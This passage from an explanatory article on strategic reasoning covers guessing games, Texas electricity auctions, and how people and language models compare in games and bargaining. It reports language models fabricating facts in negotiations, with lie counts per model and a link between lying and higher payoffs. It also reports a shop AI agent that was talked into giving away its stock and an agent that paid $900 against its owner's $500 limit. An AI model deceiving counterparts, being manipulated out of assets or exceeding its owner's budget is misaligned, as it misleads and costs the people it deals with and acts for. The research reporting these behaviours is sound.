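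These levels are not comparable with those in guessing games. Li and Schipper count rounds of eliminating inferior strategies, without a fixed level-0 player, and credit each person with the highest level that fits her choice. A buyer who follows the simple rule "assume the worst" may therefore appear to have reasoned through seven steps. When the researchers required consistency in at least 26 of the 30 rounds, 62 percent of buyers still qualified for the top level, but only 15 percent of sellers did.

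These buyers may have been more skeptical partly because a vague message in this game lists the bad possibilities, whereas a receiver who gets no message has to think of them. Practice also helped. Among students who played with four quality levels throughout, the success rate rose from 68 percent in the first half to 84 percent in the second. Students who played an easier two-level version in the first half reached only 69 percent in the second, so they had not learned an argument that they could apply to the harder game.

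### Electricity auctions in Texas

Companies with millions at stake might be expected to judge their opponents better than students who stand to lose a few dollars. In *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019) studied companies that sold electricity in Texas. Each company told the grid operator a day ahead how much it planned to produce. If demand differed from these plans, the operator held an auction for the difference, in which companies stated how much they would produce at each price. Everyone then traded at the price where supply met demand.

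A company may bid high because its power plants are expensive to run or because it predicts rivals' bids poorly, so researchers can't infer its level without knowing its costs. Here they could calculate those costs from fuel prices and each plant's efficiency. Hortaçsu and colleagues analyzed 12 companies that together had 66 percent of the state's generating capacity, using 99 weekday auctions for the 6 p.m. hour between August 2002 and January 2003. The market had been open for a year when this period began.

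They assumed that a level-0 company supplies what it has already promised in contracts and offers nothing more at any price. For companies at higher levels, the most profitable price p satisfies

p − c = (S − Q) / d,

where c is the cost of producing one more unit, S is the amount the company supplies, Q is the amount it has promised in contracts, and d is the amount of sales it expects to lose if the price rises by a dollar. Take a company that sells 100 megawatts beyond its contracts. If it expects to lose 10 megawatts for each extra dollar, it should charge $10 above cost. If it expects to lose 50, it should charge only $2 above cost.

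A level-1 company thinks its rivals will offer nothing extra however high the price goes, so it expects to lose few sales and charges too much. Companies at higher levels expect more competition and charge less. The researchers calculated what each company would have bid at every level from 0 to 20. They let a company's likely level depend on its size, and searched for the relationship between size and level that brought the predicted bids closest to the real ones.

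Small companies were the naive bidders, and only the largest bid much as equilibrium theory predicts. The smallest company, about a ninth of the size of the largest, had roughly a 50 percent chance of being at level 0, 35 percent at level 1 and 10 percent at level 2. Companies whose trading staff had degrees in economics, business or finance also tended to be at higher levels. In their slides, Hortaçsu and colleagues contrast a large company's trader, who had previously worked in energy trading, with one at a municipal utility who had spent most of his career operating the power system.

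Naive bidding cost every company except the largest at least half of the profit it could have made by taking part in the auctions. The researchers estimate that by responding optimally, a company would have earned between $4.3 million and $37.4 million more per year, depending on the company, than by offering nothing beyond its contracts.

The companies could have earned more without any theory of how their rivals thought. The grid operator published the combined bids of all companies after two days. Every company except the largest would have earned more than it did if it had simply chosen the best response to its rivals' bids from three days earlier.

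A breakdown at a nuclear plant in the fall of 2002 provided a separate test by cutting the plant's output by 2,300 megawatts for about two months. This reduced competition and made it profitable for other companies to raise their prices more steeply as they sold more. The three largest companies did so. The three smallest did not react to the breakdown, although they adjusted their bids when their own costs changed. When the researchers estimated their model without data from these months, it explained 56 percent of the variation in profits during the breakdown, compared with 25 percent for a model in which every company responds optimally to its rivals.

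The companies' exact levels are less certain than the fact that they made mistakes. The researchers chose their definition of level 0 partly because some small companies bid that way, and Pakes (2017), commenting on an earlier version of the study, noted that it had to rely on detailed assumptions that nobody had tested. Interviews with some of the companies also suggest that staff at small ones had little time for these auctions and didn't consider how rivals would respond. Such a company may behave like a level-0 or level-1 player without having any opinion of its rivals. It is also unclear how quickly companies learned. An earlier paper by Hortacsu and Puller, *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets*, reports that smaller companies moved closer to optimal bidding over time, while the 2019 study found hardly any improvement.

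### Transfers, waste and shared gains

A deeper reasoner sometimes gains at the other player's expense, but not always. In the invasion game, the Germans lose exactly what the Allies win by deception. In the 11–20 game, the experimenter provides the bonus, and a player who asks for 19 gets 19 even if the other player undercuts him.

In Li and Schipper's game, fooling a buyer mostly transfers money from the buyer to the seller. If the quality is 1 and the buyer purchases two units instead of one, the buyer's payoff falls from $14 to $8 while the seller's rises from $4 to $8, so together they lose $2. Too much suspicion is far more wasteful. If the quality is 4 but the buyer purchases only one unit, the buyer gets $7 instead of $20 and the seller gets $4 instead of $16, so their combined payoff falls from $36 to $11. A seller with a good product therefore gains about as much as the buyer does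 when the buyer understands her message.

More reasoning can also leave a group worse off. In Benndorf and colleagues' game, all six workers earn 483 if nobody discloses. If all of them reason to the end, five pay the fee of 100 to disclose, and total earnings fall from 2,898 to 2,398. Only the most productive worker gains, earning 507. Disclosure creates no value in this game, but in a real labor market it might help employers put people in suitable jobs.

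In Texas, naive bidding wasted resources. Small companies asked such high prices that some of their cheap plants stood idle while more expensive plants ran instead. Hortaçsu and colleagues simulated how production costs would change if companies became more sophisticated, either on their own or by merging with a company that already was:

| Change | Costs when the grid needs more power | Costs when it needs less |
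|---|---|---|
| Six smallest companies reason like the median company | −7.0% | −18.4% |
| Companies above the median reason like the largest | −2.7% | −13.4% |
| Smallest and largest companies merge | −2.6% | −6.5% |
| Median and largest companies merge | +10.3% | +10.4% |
| Two largest companies merge | +18.4% | +48.7% |

Better reasoning by the small companies would raise their own profits and reduce waste. Most of the savings would occur even if their rivals didn't notice the change. When the grid needs more power, for example, costs would still fall by 6.2 percent instead of 7.0. If the largest company takes over a smaller one, a more sophisticated bidder controls the smaller company's plants, but the market loses a competitor. The better bidding outweighs the lost competition when the smallest company is taken over, but costs rise when the median or second-largest company is.

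## What do people expect of AI opponents, and are they right?

The electricity companies in Texas could study their rivals' past bids, but someone playing an unfamiliar game against a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text, like those behind ChatGPT) usually has no such record. She may know that these models pass difficult exams or have caught one in a silly mistake, but she can't tell from either how many steps ahead it will reason.

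### Students against ChatGPT and Claude

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports an experiment from April 2024 in which 72 students played the two-thirds guessing game in groups of three for a prize of £3. They first played against two other students. They later played again, after being told that their two opponents would be ChatGPT and Claude, described as advanced chatbots. The students saw no results until the end.

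The average guess fell from 29 against students to 23 against the models (p = 0.004). Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by 18.2 on average, while 37.7 percent guessed higher, by 7.3 on average. The share who chose zero rose from 4.2 percent (three students) to 15.3 percent (11 students). These zeros account for much of the drop. Without them, the averages were 30.5 and 27.2, and the difference was marginally significant.

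Barak and Costa-Gomes asked the students to explain their choices. Of the 11 who chose zero against the models, six thought the models could reason their way to zero or would already know the game. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero, so that all three players would share the prize. This is surprising, because three players who all choose 25 also share the prize equally, and cooperating doesn't make the prize larger. Barak and Costa-Gomes suggest that these students had also noticed that zero is the equilibrium.

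Practice may explain part of the fall. Every student had played six versions of the game against people before playing against the models, including some two-player versions where a guess of zero could never lose. A student who noticed this might later have chosen zero against any opponent. In one of the four sessions, the three-player game against people came first, which left the most room for such learning. Without the 18 students in that session, the average guess fell by only 4.1, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.153). The share of zeros still rose from 5.6 to 16.7 percent (p = 0.066). The students' explanations suggest that the opponent mattered to those who chose zero, but it is less certain that the group as a whole expected more of the models.

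The paper also reports that strong reasoners were more likely to choose zero against the models, but its counts are inconsistent. To qualify as a strong reasoner, a student had to choose zero in at least one two-player game, respond correctly to a list of known guesses, and act consistently with her own predictions about other students. Twelve students met all three conditions, but the statistical comparison uses the 17 who met the last one. The paper also attributes four of the 11 zeros to strong reasoners in one place and six in another. On either count, about a third of the strong reasoners chose zero, compared with about a tenth of the others.

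### Why overestimating the models cost nothing

Barak and Costa-Gomes had given the game to the two models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, in February 2024. Both answered 50, the average guess of a level-0 player. Claude 2 compared the two extremes and chose the middle. GPT-3.5 also recommended the middle, but attributed this strategy to the "centipede game", a different game.

The students had therefore overestimated these models. In a group of three, a guess of 23 is the best response to opponents who average about 40. A player who forgets that her own number counts would choose 23 if she expected them to average about 35. If both opponents guess 50, the guess that hits the target exactly is 28.6, almost the same as the students' average guess against one another.

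Yet even the students who chose zero won. When a student guessed 0 and the two models each guessed 50, the average was 33.3 and the target was 22.2, so the student missed by 22.2 and the models by 27.8. Any guess below 50 would have won the whole prize, so the students could not tell from their payoffs that they had misjudged the models.

The same is true whenever the two opponents choose the same number, whatever it is. The game then works like the two-player version, in which the lower number wins. Zero loses only if the lower of the other two guesses is less than 80 percent of the higher one, as with 30 and 60. A student who expected ChatGPT and Claude to give identical answers therefore had a good reason to choose zero, even without knowing what those answers would be.

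### A hundred trips to nine states

In a guessing game, the natural response to a cleverer opponent is to guess a lower number. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) studied a game with no such simple response, Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide limited resources among several battlefields. In their version, the players were presidential candidates who each divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. The candidate who made more trips to a state won its single vote, and the candidate with more votes won the match.

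The most obvious plan is to make about 11 trips to each state. A player can beat it by giving up one state and using those trips to win the other eight. Her opponent can beat that plan by giving up two states, and so on. Dagaev and colleagues count each abandoned state as one step of reasoning, up to four. A player who gives up a fifth state has only four strong ones left, too few to win. When people played only against other people, 55 percent concentrated on five states, which corresponds to four steps.

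More than 200 volunteers submitted plans for three tournaments in the fall of 2025, and each plan played every other plan in its tournament once. The first tournament was for people only. The second added one plan from each of several popular language models, and the third had 207 plans from people and 207 from models. The volunteers knew about these differences and could submit a new plan for each tournament, but they changed their plans only modestly.

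People took the top ten places in all three tournaments. In the third, they won an average of 4.63 votes per match, compared with 4.37 for the models. The models' plans were also more stereotyped. About 27 percent of them divided the trips almost equally, compared with 7 percent of people's plans. Of the numbers the models chose, 43 percent ended in 1, such as 11 or 21.

Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people outperform language models at this game. That is true of the average model in the tournament, but not of the best ones. Each plan in the third tournament played 413 matches and earned one point for a win and half a point for a tie. Since every match awards one point in total, we can work out the average for people from the models' scores:

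| Who submitted the plan | Average points |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 294 |
| Grok 4 | 291 |
| GPT-5 | 277 |
| o3 | 268 |
| Qwen3-Max | 238 |
| **People** | **238** |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 210 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 209 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 178 |
| **All 26 models** | **175** |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 132 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67 |

The remaining models were other versions of Llama, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, along with Mistral, GLM, MiniMax and OpenAI's open-weight models. Many were small, which lowers the models' average. Four of the strongest models of 2025 scored well above the average person, though the best person scored 357.

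It isn't clear what the volunteers expected of the models. Some may have thought models would play much as people do. Others may have expected them to play differently but not known how to respond, since a player can know that an opponent is clever without knowing which states to give up. They also had little to gain from a new plan. The plan that won the first tournament also won the second and came fourth in the third. It made more than 11 trips to each of five states, so it could beat an equal split by five votes to four, and it could also beat many of the plans people submitted. The main prizes were signed popular science books, which may not have encouraged anyone to work out three separate plans.

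### How far do language models reason?

Later models guessed lower than GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reports that Alekseenko and colleagues (2025) gave guessing games to what Teo calls frontier models, without listing them. The models guessed around 18, compared with 37 for people. But according to Dagaev and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that study, the models failed to exploit the dominant strategy in two-player games.

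Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*, found the same weakness in four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They compared the models' guesses in a two-player game with those of students and of professionals who knew game theory:

| Player | Average guess | Chose zero |
|---|---|---|
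| Students | 35.6 | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.7 | never |
| Professionals | 27.7 | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.9 | never |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.3 | never |
| GPT-4o | 11.2 | never |

GPT-4o's average guess corresponds to reasoning between three and four steps ahead. But it didn't choose zero, the one guess that can never lose, while a tenth of the students did. Trencsenyi and colleagues suspect that the models had learned from texts about games with three or more players, where zero is usually a bad choice.

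Such results leave open whether a model is working out a game or reproducing a solution from its training text, which probably includes decades of research on guessing games. Teo (2026) argues in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that models retrieve textbook solutions to well-known games, which would explain why they don't make the mistakes people make when they can't reason any further. This view has some support from a recent experiment in which models kept playing the familiar strategy after researchers had changed the payoffs so that a different one was correct.

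*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) cites that experiment and therefore tests models on games they were unlikely to have seen. In its version of the 11–20 game, players request between 50 and 70. A player who requests exactly two less than her opponent gets a bonus of 24, and one who requests exactly one less gets a bonus of 8. The chain of best responses falls from 70 to 50 in ten steps of two.

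They also designed a game for five players in a ring. Each player gets a bonus for asking for exactly three less than the neighbor on one side, and a smaller bonus for asking for exactly seven more than the neighbor on the other. The chain begins 20, 17, 14, 11 and then jumps up to 18, so a model can't find the answer by subtracting the same number each time. The other two games were an auction in which everyone pays their bid but only the highest bidder wins, and a game in which two players make demands on a fixed sum.

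Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. In one condition, they told the model how far its opponent reasons. In the other, the model could look at 30 of the opponent's past choices and had to work this out for itself. The table shows how often the models made exactly the right choice, from the least to the most accurate model, when the past choices contained little randomness:

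| Game | Told the opponent's level | Shown 30 past choices |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Five-player ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Demands on a fixed sum | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

The tasks took between one and ten steps. When the opponent's level was known, DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma made the right choice in 71 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the model and the game, although Gemma tended to fail at nine and ten steps. Few people go beyond three steps in the original 11–20 game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest in every game because, although its individual steps were correct, it tended to stop one short when the task required more than four. A player who stops one step short can miss the bonus. Against an opponent who asks for 62, the best request is 60, which earns 84 with the bonus, while a player who stops one step earlier also asks for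 62 and earns only 62.

The models did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's level. When the past choices came from an opponent who didn't reason at all, the models correctly identified that opponent's usual choice but then took several steps of reasoning when only one was needed. All four models did better when they explicitly considered what the opponent expected of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in only 6 percent of cases, but its accuracy was 40 percent when it did and 19 percent when it didn't.

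In the terms used for people, these models have a high cognitive bound but often form the wrong belief about the opponent. At least in games like these, they can carry out many more steps of reasoning than most people, but they are worse at judging how many steps to take than at carrying them out.

Their reasoning may also be less reliable over repeated rounds. Teo had versions of Qwen 2.5, an older family of models, play a game in which four players repeatedly decide how much to contribute to a common fund. People contribute less as the rounds go on, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose, and didn't drop in the last round even when it was known to be the last. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark of 25 models by Affonso in which other models did stop cooperating in the final round.

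### What models expect of people

To win a guessing game against people, a model has to predict how many steps of reasoning they will take. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 20 models play the two-thirds game against the recorded choices of real players. The models saw the results of earlier rounds and picked a number for the next one. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest win rate, at 17 percent, followed by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.2 at 16 percent. The win rate was 12 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8 percent for GPT-5.4.

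A win rate of 17 percent is about average in a group of six but well above average in a group of 20, where the average player wins 5 percent of the time. The comparison between models is easier to interpret. GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, won about twice as often as GPT-5.4, which does.

The models' opening guesses suggest a reason. Huang and colleagues gave each model the rules, asked repeatedly for a first-round number, and measured how far, on average, its guesses would have to move to match the distribution of human guesses. This distance was 35.5 for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra, as we would expect if the two models nearly always guessed zero and people averaged 35.5. It was about 19 for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

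The models could describe human play fairly well, although their own choices did not reflect this. Huang and colleagues also asked them to describe the whole distribution of human choices instead of naming one choice at a time. Over nine roles and games, including the guessing game, their average distance from the human distribution fell from 24.9 to 6.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 26.7 to 8.9 for Claude Opus 5 and from 21.3 to 5.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even a fresh sample of the same people's choices would be about 2 away. People are similarly inconsistent when they credit an opponent with some thought and then choose as if the opponent had none.

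This gap also matters to researchers who want to use models as substitutes for human participants. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) tested many models on the 11–20 game, and nearly all of its methods failed to reproduce human choices.

Predicting individuals is harder still. When Huang and colleagues showed models a person's earlier guesses in the guessing game, most general-purpose models missed the next guess by about 11 points on average. When the models saw only how the person had played other games, even the best predictions were off by about 25 points on a scale of 100, averaged over all the games. Further training on human data improved predictions of the whole distribution by 46 to 63 percent, but predictions of individuals by only 4 to 12 percent. This fits the evidence that a group's mixture of levels is more stable than any one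 member's level.

Whether models expect less of people than of other models remains unclear. A good test would give a model the same game twice and change only the description of its opponents, as Barak and Costa-Gomes did with students. The Blotto tournaments came close, because their instructions told the models to expect mostly human opponents in the second tournament and equal numbers of people and models in the third. The share of models' plans that divided the trips almost equally rose from 17 to 27 percent. But the second tournament had only one plan per model and the third had about eight, so the rise may reflect which models submitted the plans more than what they expected.

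### Which way do people err?

In 2024, students expected ChatGPT and Claude to play more strategically than GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did. Against some 2026 models, the same students' guesses would be too high. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra seem to choose zero when they see only the rules, and if both opponents choose zero, anyone who chooses a higher number loses. The 11 students who chose zero would have shared the prize, while the other 61 would have underestimated their opponents.

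An expectation that was too high for one generation of models can therefore be too low for a later one. People who have used newer models may now expect more of them, but an experiment from 2024 can't show this. In the more recent Blotto tournaments, people treated models much like other people, so they overestimated most of the 26 models and underestimated the best four.

A general impression that AI is improving would not be enough to correct these errors. The students in the 2024 experiment knew their opponents only as ChatGPT and Claude, names that have covered many models. In the Blotto tournaments, models that played at the same time had average scores ranging from 67 to 294, so no single expectation about "AI" could have been right for all of them.

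A model's choice depends on whom it thinks it is playing, not just on its ability. The six students who expected the models to reason to zero assumed that a capable player chooses the equilibrium. But a capable player who expects people to guess around 30 should not write zero in a large group. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.4 less than three weeks later. Given the same rules, GPT-5.4 apparently went to zero, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed much closer to the numbers people choose.

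## How do people fare when they bargain with a stronger AI?

In a guessing game or a Blotto tournament, people commit to a choice and then learn the result. When they bargain, they can also watch the other side's offers, ask questions, bluff and walk away. Predicting how much the other side will concede gives a negotiator an advantage, but so does calculating more accurately, waiting longer or lying.

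Researchers measure who did better by comparing a deal with what each side would have got without it. Suppose a dealer has offered Ann $300 for her piano. That is her walk-away value, the amount she gets if she makes no deal with Bob. Bob can buy a similar piano elsewhere for $500, so he should pay Ann no more than that. The surplus is the total they gain by making a deal instead of walking away, which here is $200 whatever price they agree on. At $380, Ann gets $80 of the surplus, or 40 percent, and Bob gets the other $120.

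Each side normally knows only its own walk-away value. If Ann could work out Bob's, she could hold out for $490, and he would still be better off accepting. Bob therefore has a reason to pretend he has a cheaper option, which gives Ann reason to doubt him.

Computer programs negotiated successfully with people before the current language models existed. In 2022, researchers at Meta presented Cicero, a program that played Diplomacy. In this board game, seven players compete for territory and make private agreements between moves. Cicero used a language model to write its messages and a planning program to predict the other players' moves. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average. Diplomacy also rewards tactical skill on the board, so the score doesn't show how well Cicero bargained.

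### Business students against GPT-5

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested bargaining more directly. Students finishing a negotiation course at an American business school each tried to sell a small property to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The two sides negotiated only the price, over at most six rounds of messages. Any deal divided a surplus of $200,000.

Of 89 sessions, 82 ended in a deal. The main analysis used 68 of these, chosen at random so that the student and GPT-5 spoke first equally often. The students got $79,449 on average, or 39.7 percent of the surplus (95 percent confidence interval 35.5 to 44.2), and GPT-5 got the remaining $120,551.

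In half of the 68 sessions, GPT-5 was prompted to privately summarize the offers so far, infer the student's priorities and limits, and plan its next move before each message. The students got 37.6 percent against this version and 41.9 percent against the ordinary one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Prompting GPT-5 to think explicitly about its opponent therefore added little, perhaps because it already did so without the prompt.

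Part of GPT-5's advantage may have come from its role, since it was always the buyer. Estimates by Zhu and colleagues from a similar price negotiation between language models imply that, if two models were equally skilled, the one in the better role would get about 60 percent of the surplus. If buying the property gave GPT-5 as large an advantage, its role could explain the whole gap between it and the students. Having students play the buyer as well, or sell to one another, would have settled the question.

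In another exercise, the students negotiated a job offer with GPT-5, and the result was different:

| | Property sale | Job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Issues to settle | 1 | 7 |
| Student's role | always the seller | recruiter or candidate |
| Setting | in class | take-home final assignment |
| Preparation | negotiation course | the course and coaching on trade-offs |
| GPT-5's extra help | in half of the sessions | in all sessions |
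| Sessions analyzed | 68 | 40 |
| Students' share of the surplus | 39.7% | 53.8% |

The students' 53.8 percent did not differ significantly from 50 percent (p = 0.40). The confidence interval runs from 44.5 to 62.9 percent, so they may have done slightly worse than GPT-5 or considerably better.

When price is the only issue, each dollar one side gains costs the other a dollar, but with several issues, the two sides can make trades that benefit both. Suppose that if the candidate starts a month later, the recruiter loses 1,000 points and the candidate gains 4,000. If the candidate accepts 2,500 points less in salary in return, each gains 1,500. Whoever notices the trade first can propose terms that keep most of the gain, and the students had just been coached in finding such trades.

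Coaching is a plausible reason for the better result, but there was no uncoached group for comparison. The students may also have benefited from working at home or from not always being the seller. It is less likely that GPT-5 was weak at this task, because GPT-5 with its extra help had the highest estimated skill when 13 models negotiated the same job offer with one another.

Outcomes also depended more on chance in the job offers. When models negotiated with one another, the split of the surplus varied about twice as much between deals in the job offer as in the price negotiation, so a modest advantage for GPT-5 would be hard to detect in 40 sessions.

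A person's earnings also depend on how much surplus the pair creates. In a similar job negotiation, 23 pairs of students achieved 87.4 percent of the largest possible surplus on average, while pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96 percent, or 97 percent with the extra help. If a student and GPT-5 achieved 97 percent together, the student could accept 45 percent of that surplus and earn as much as she would from an even split with a classmate. Some models created less surplus than the students. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents achieved 80 percent without the help, and pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents 75 percent.

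Holding firm on a price for six rounds is also easier than dealing with customers who can try anything. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes an AI agent that ran a shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Journalists talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock.

### Does lying pay?

A negotiator can gain by lying about their walk-away value, just as an army can gain by lying about where it will land, if the other side believes the lie. To measure how often models lied to one another, Zhu and colleagues had a judge model read each transcript and both sides' private instructions and count false statements of fact, such as an invented order from a boss or a false spending limit. It did not count exaggerated opening offers or vague complaints about the budget.

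Gemini 3 Pro told about 40 lies per 100 messages, GPT-5 about 23 and Grok 4 about 11. Several models lied much more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told 50 lies per 100 messages in price negotiations, compared with 23 in negotiations over several issues. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because claims about costs or rival quotes are hard to check. Gemini 3 Pro, however, lied less when price was the only issue, telling 24 lies per 100 messages compared with 48 when there were several issues.

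The researchers then compared lying with results in 3,270 deals that covered more than one issue. A side that told one more lie per message than its opponent got 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus. Few opponents differed that much, and a difference of one standard deviation (0.575 lies per message) went with a gain of 1.86 points. The comparison controls for which models were negotiating, so the result isn't just due to strong models lying more. But it can't establish that the lies caused the gains, and it leaves out the price negotiations, where lying was often more common.

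Bluffing probably doesn't explain most of GPT-5's advantage over the students. In price negotiations with other models, GPT-5 told 29 lies per 100 messages with ordinary instructions and 13 with the extra help. Against the students, its share was at least as large with this help as without it. If GPT-5 also lied less to the students when it had the help, its share should have fallen if most of its advantage came from bluffing.

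### Trading chips

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, found that people and language models can earn similar amounts while bargaining in different ways. They had 216 people trade colored chips in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each color. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value for every other color, between 10 cents and $1. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, the first can swap it for a green chip from the second, gaining 30 cents while the second gains 40. The players took turns proposing swaps, nine in all.

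The researchers then gave the same chips and values to groups of language models, either GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and to groups of Bayesian agents, programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent starts by assigning a probability to each value the other players might have. Whenever someone accepts or rejects a swap, it rules out the values that don't fit that choice. It then proposes the swap with the highest expected gain for itself.

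The Bayesian agents achieved between 74 and 80 percent of the largest possible gains, depending on the number of colors. With three colors, language models reached up to 62 percent and people 59 percent. The Bayesian agents proposed swaps that favored themselves, and the other players often rejected them. The language models made cautious proposals that left much of the gain to others, who usually accepted. People's proposals looked fairer, but people rejected one another's proposals more often than models did.

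The most successful traders, the Bayesian agents, used only one step of reasoning, treating the other players as if they didn't think about anyone else. A Bayesian agent assumes that the others accept any swap that leaves them better off, without considering what their answer reveals or whether a better offer might come along. Its advantage seems to come from tracking exactly what each answer implies, which is difficult for a person to do in her head.

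Every group contained only one kind of player, so no human in this experiment bargained with an AI system. The language models' generosity worked well when they bargained with each other, but a tougher trader might have exploited it. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may bargain differently.

### When both sides send an agent

Companies have started to let AI agents negotiate for them. Walmart, for example, uses them for small contracts with thousands of suppliers (Liang and Xu, 2026, *When LLM Agents Negotiate*). A person who sends an agent doesn't have to outthink the other side herself, but she can still lose if the other side's agent is better.

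Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. Each received a budget of $100. Claude agents then advertised the items, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The participants didn't know about this difference. They later exchanged the goods from one of the Opus-only markets, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

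The stronger model got better results for its owners:

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling an item | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for an item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for an item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The average price was $20.05, so the price differences amount to 12 or 13 percent. They were probably larger as a share of the surplus. If a seller would accept $8 for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to $16, the surplus is $8, and a $2.68 change in price moves about a third of it from one to the other.

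The price estimates compare sales of the same item in different markets. In one example, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, attracted several bidders and sold it for $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and settled for $35. Anthropic cautions that the agents chose which deals to make. If Opus was better at finding good trading partners, the estimates overstate its advantage in haggling, though its owners would have benefited either way.

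The gap between agents was smaller in another set of simulations. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 percent more in retail price negotiations than they would have if the agents had been equally capable. Agents could also overspend. One buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone, and the agent negotiated a discount from about $1,000 but then agreed to pay $900.

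### Did the losers notice?

Anthropic concluded that people represented by the weaker model, Haiku, did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Before learning which model had represented them, participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that the deal favored neither side and 1 or 7 meant that it was unfair to one of them. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those by Haiku agents 4.06.

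These averages could hide some complaints. If 1 meant unfair to the seller and 7 meant unfair to the buyer, Haiku owners who had sold too cheaply would have given low ratings and those who had paid too much would have given high ones, which could average out to about 4.

Participants also ranked the four bundles of purchases and sales their agents had arranged in the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus bundle and 11 the Haiku bundle. If people had no preference between the models, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time (p = 0.345).

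People may still have been able to tell the difference. With 28 people, the result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred the same model. Even if 65 percent of all users preferred the Opus bundle, a sample of 28 would reach that threshold only about 31 percent of the time. The observed 61 percent is compatible with a true figure between about 40 and 80 percent, so the data rule out a nearly unanimous preference for Opus but not a clear majority.

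The ranking also tests only indirectly whether participants noticed which agent had bargained better. Someone might see that she had paid $3 too much for a lamp and still prefer that bundle because she wanted the lamp. Anthropic asked participants how satisfied they were and how fair the deals seemed, but neither question tests this directly.

However, these participants could see what their agents had achieved in four versions of the same market, which ordinary customers cannot do. A person who sells a bicycle once, for $38, cannot know that another agent would have got $65 for it from the same buyer, as one did in Project Deal. She could be satisfied with the price and still have lost much of the surplus.

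### Can better instructions make up for a weaker model?

Some participants in Project Deal told their agents to bargain hard, while others asked them to be friendly. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave such instructions received about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the remaining difference was about $1 and not significant.

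Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) studied the same question in a more controlled market. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Anthropic reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected an agent's bargaining results more than the instructions did.

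The bigger problem was that the agents had too little information about their owners. Participants ranked ten books, and when the agents predicted which of two books a person would prefer, they were right 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. An agent that mispredicts what its owner wants can bargain skillfully and still get the wrong book. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

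Other studies suggest that instructions can matter more than they did in Project Deal. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), participants in a competition wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with one another more than 180,000 times. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, and dominant agents were especially good at claiming a large share. These are correlations across many sets of instructions, whereas Project Deal mainly tested how people's own requests for hard bargaining affected prices.

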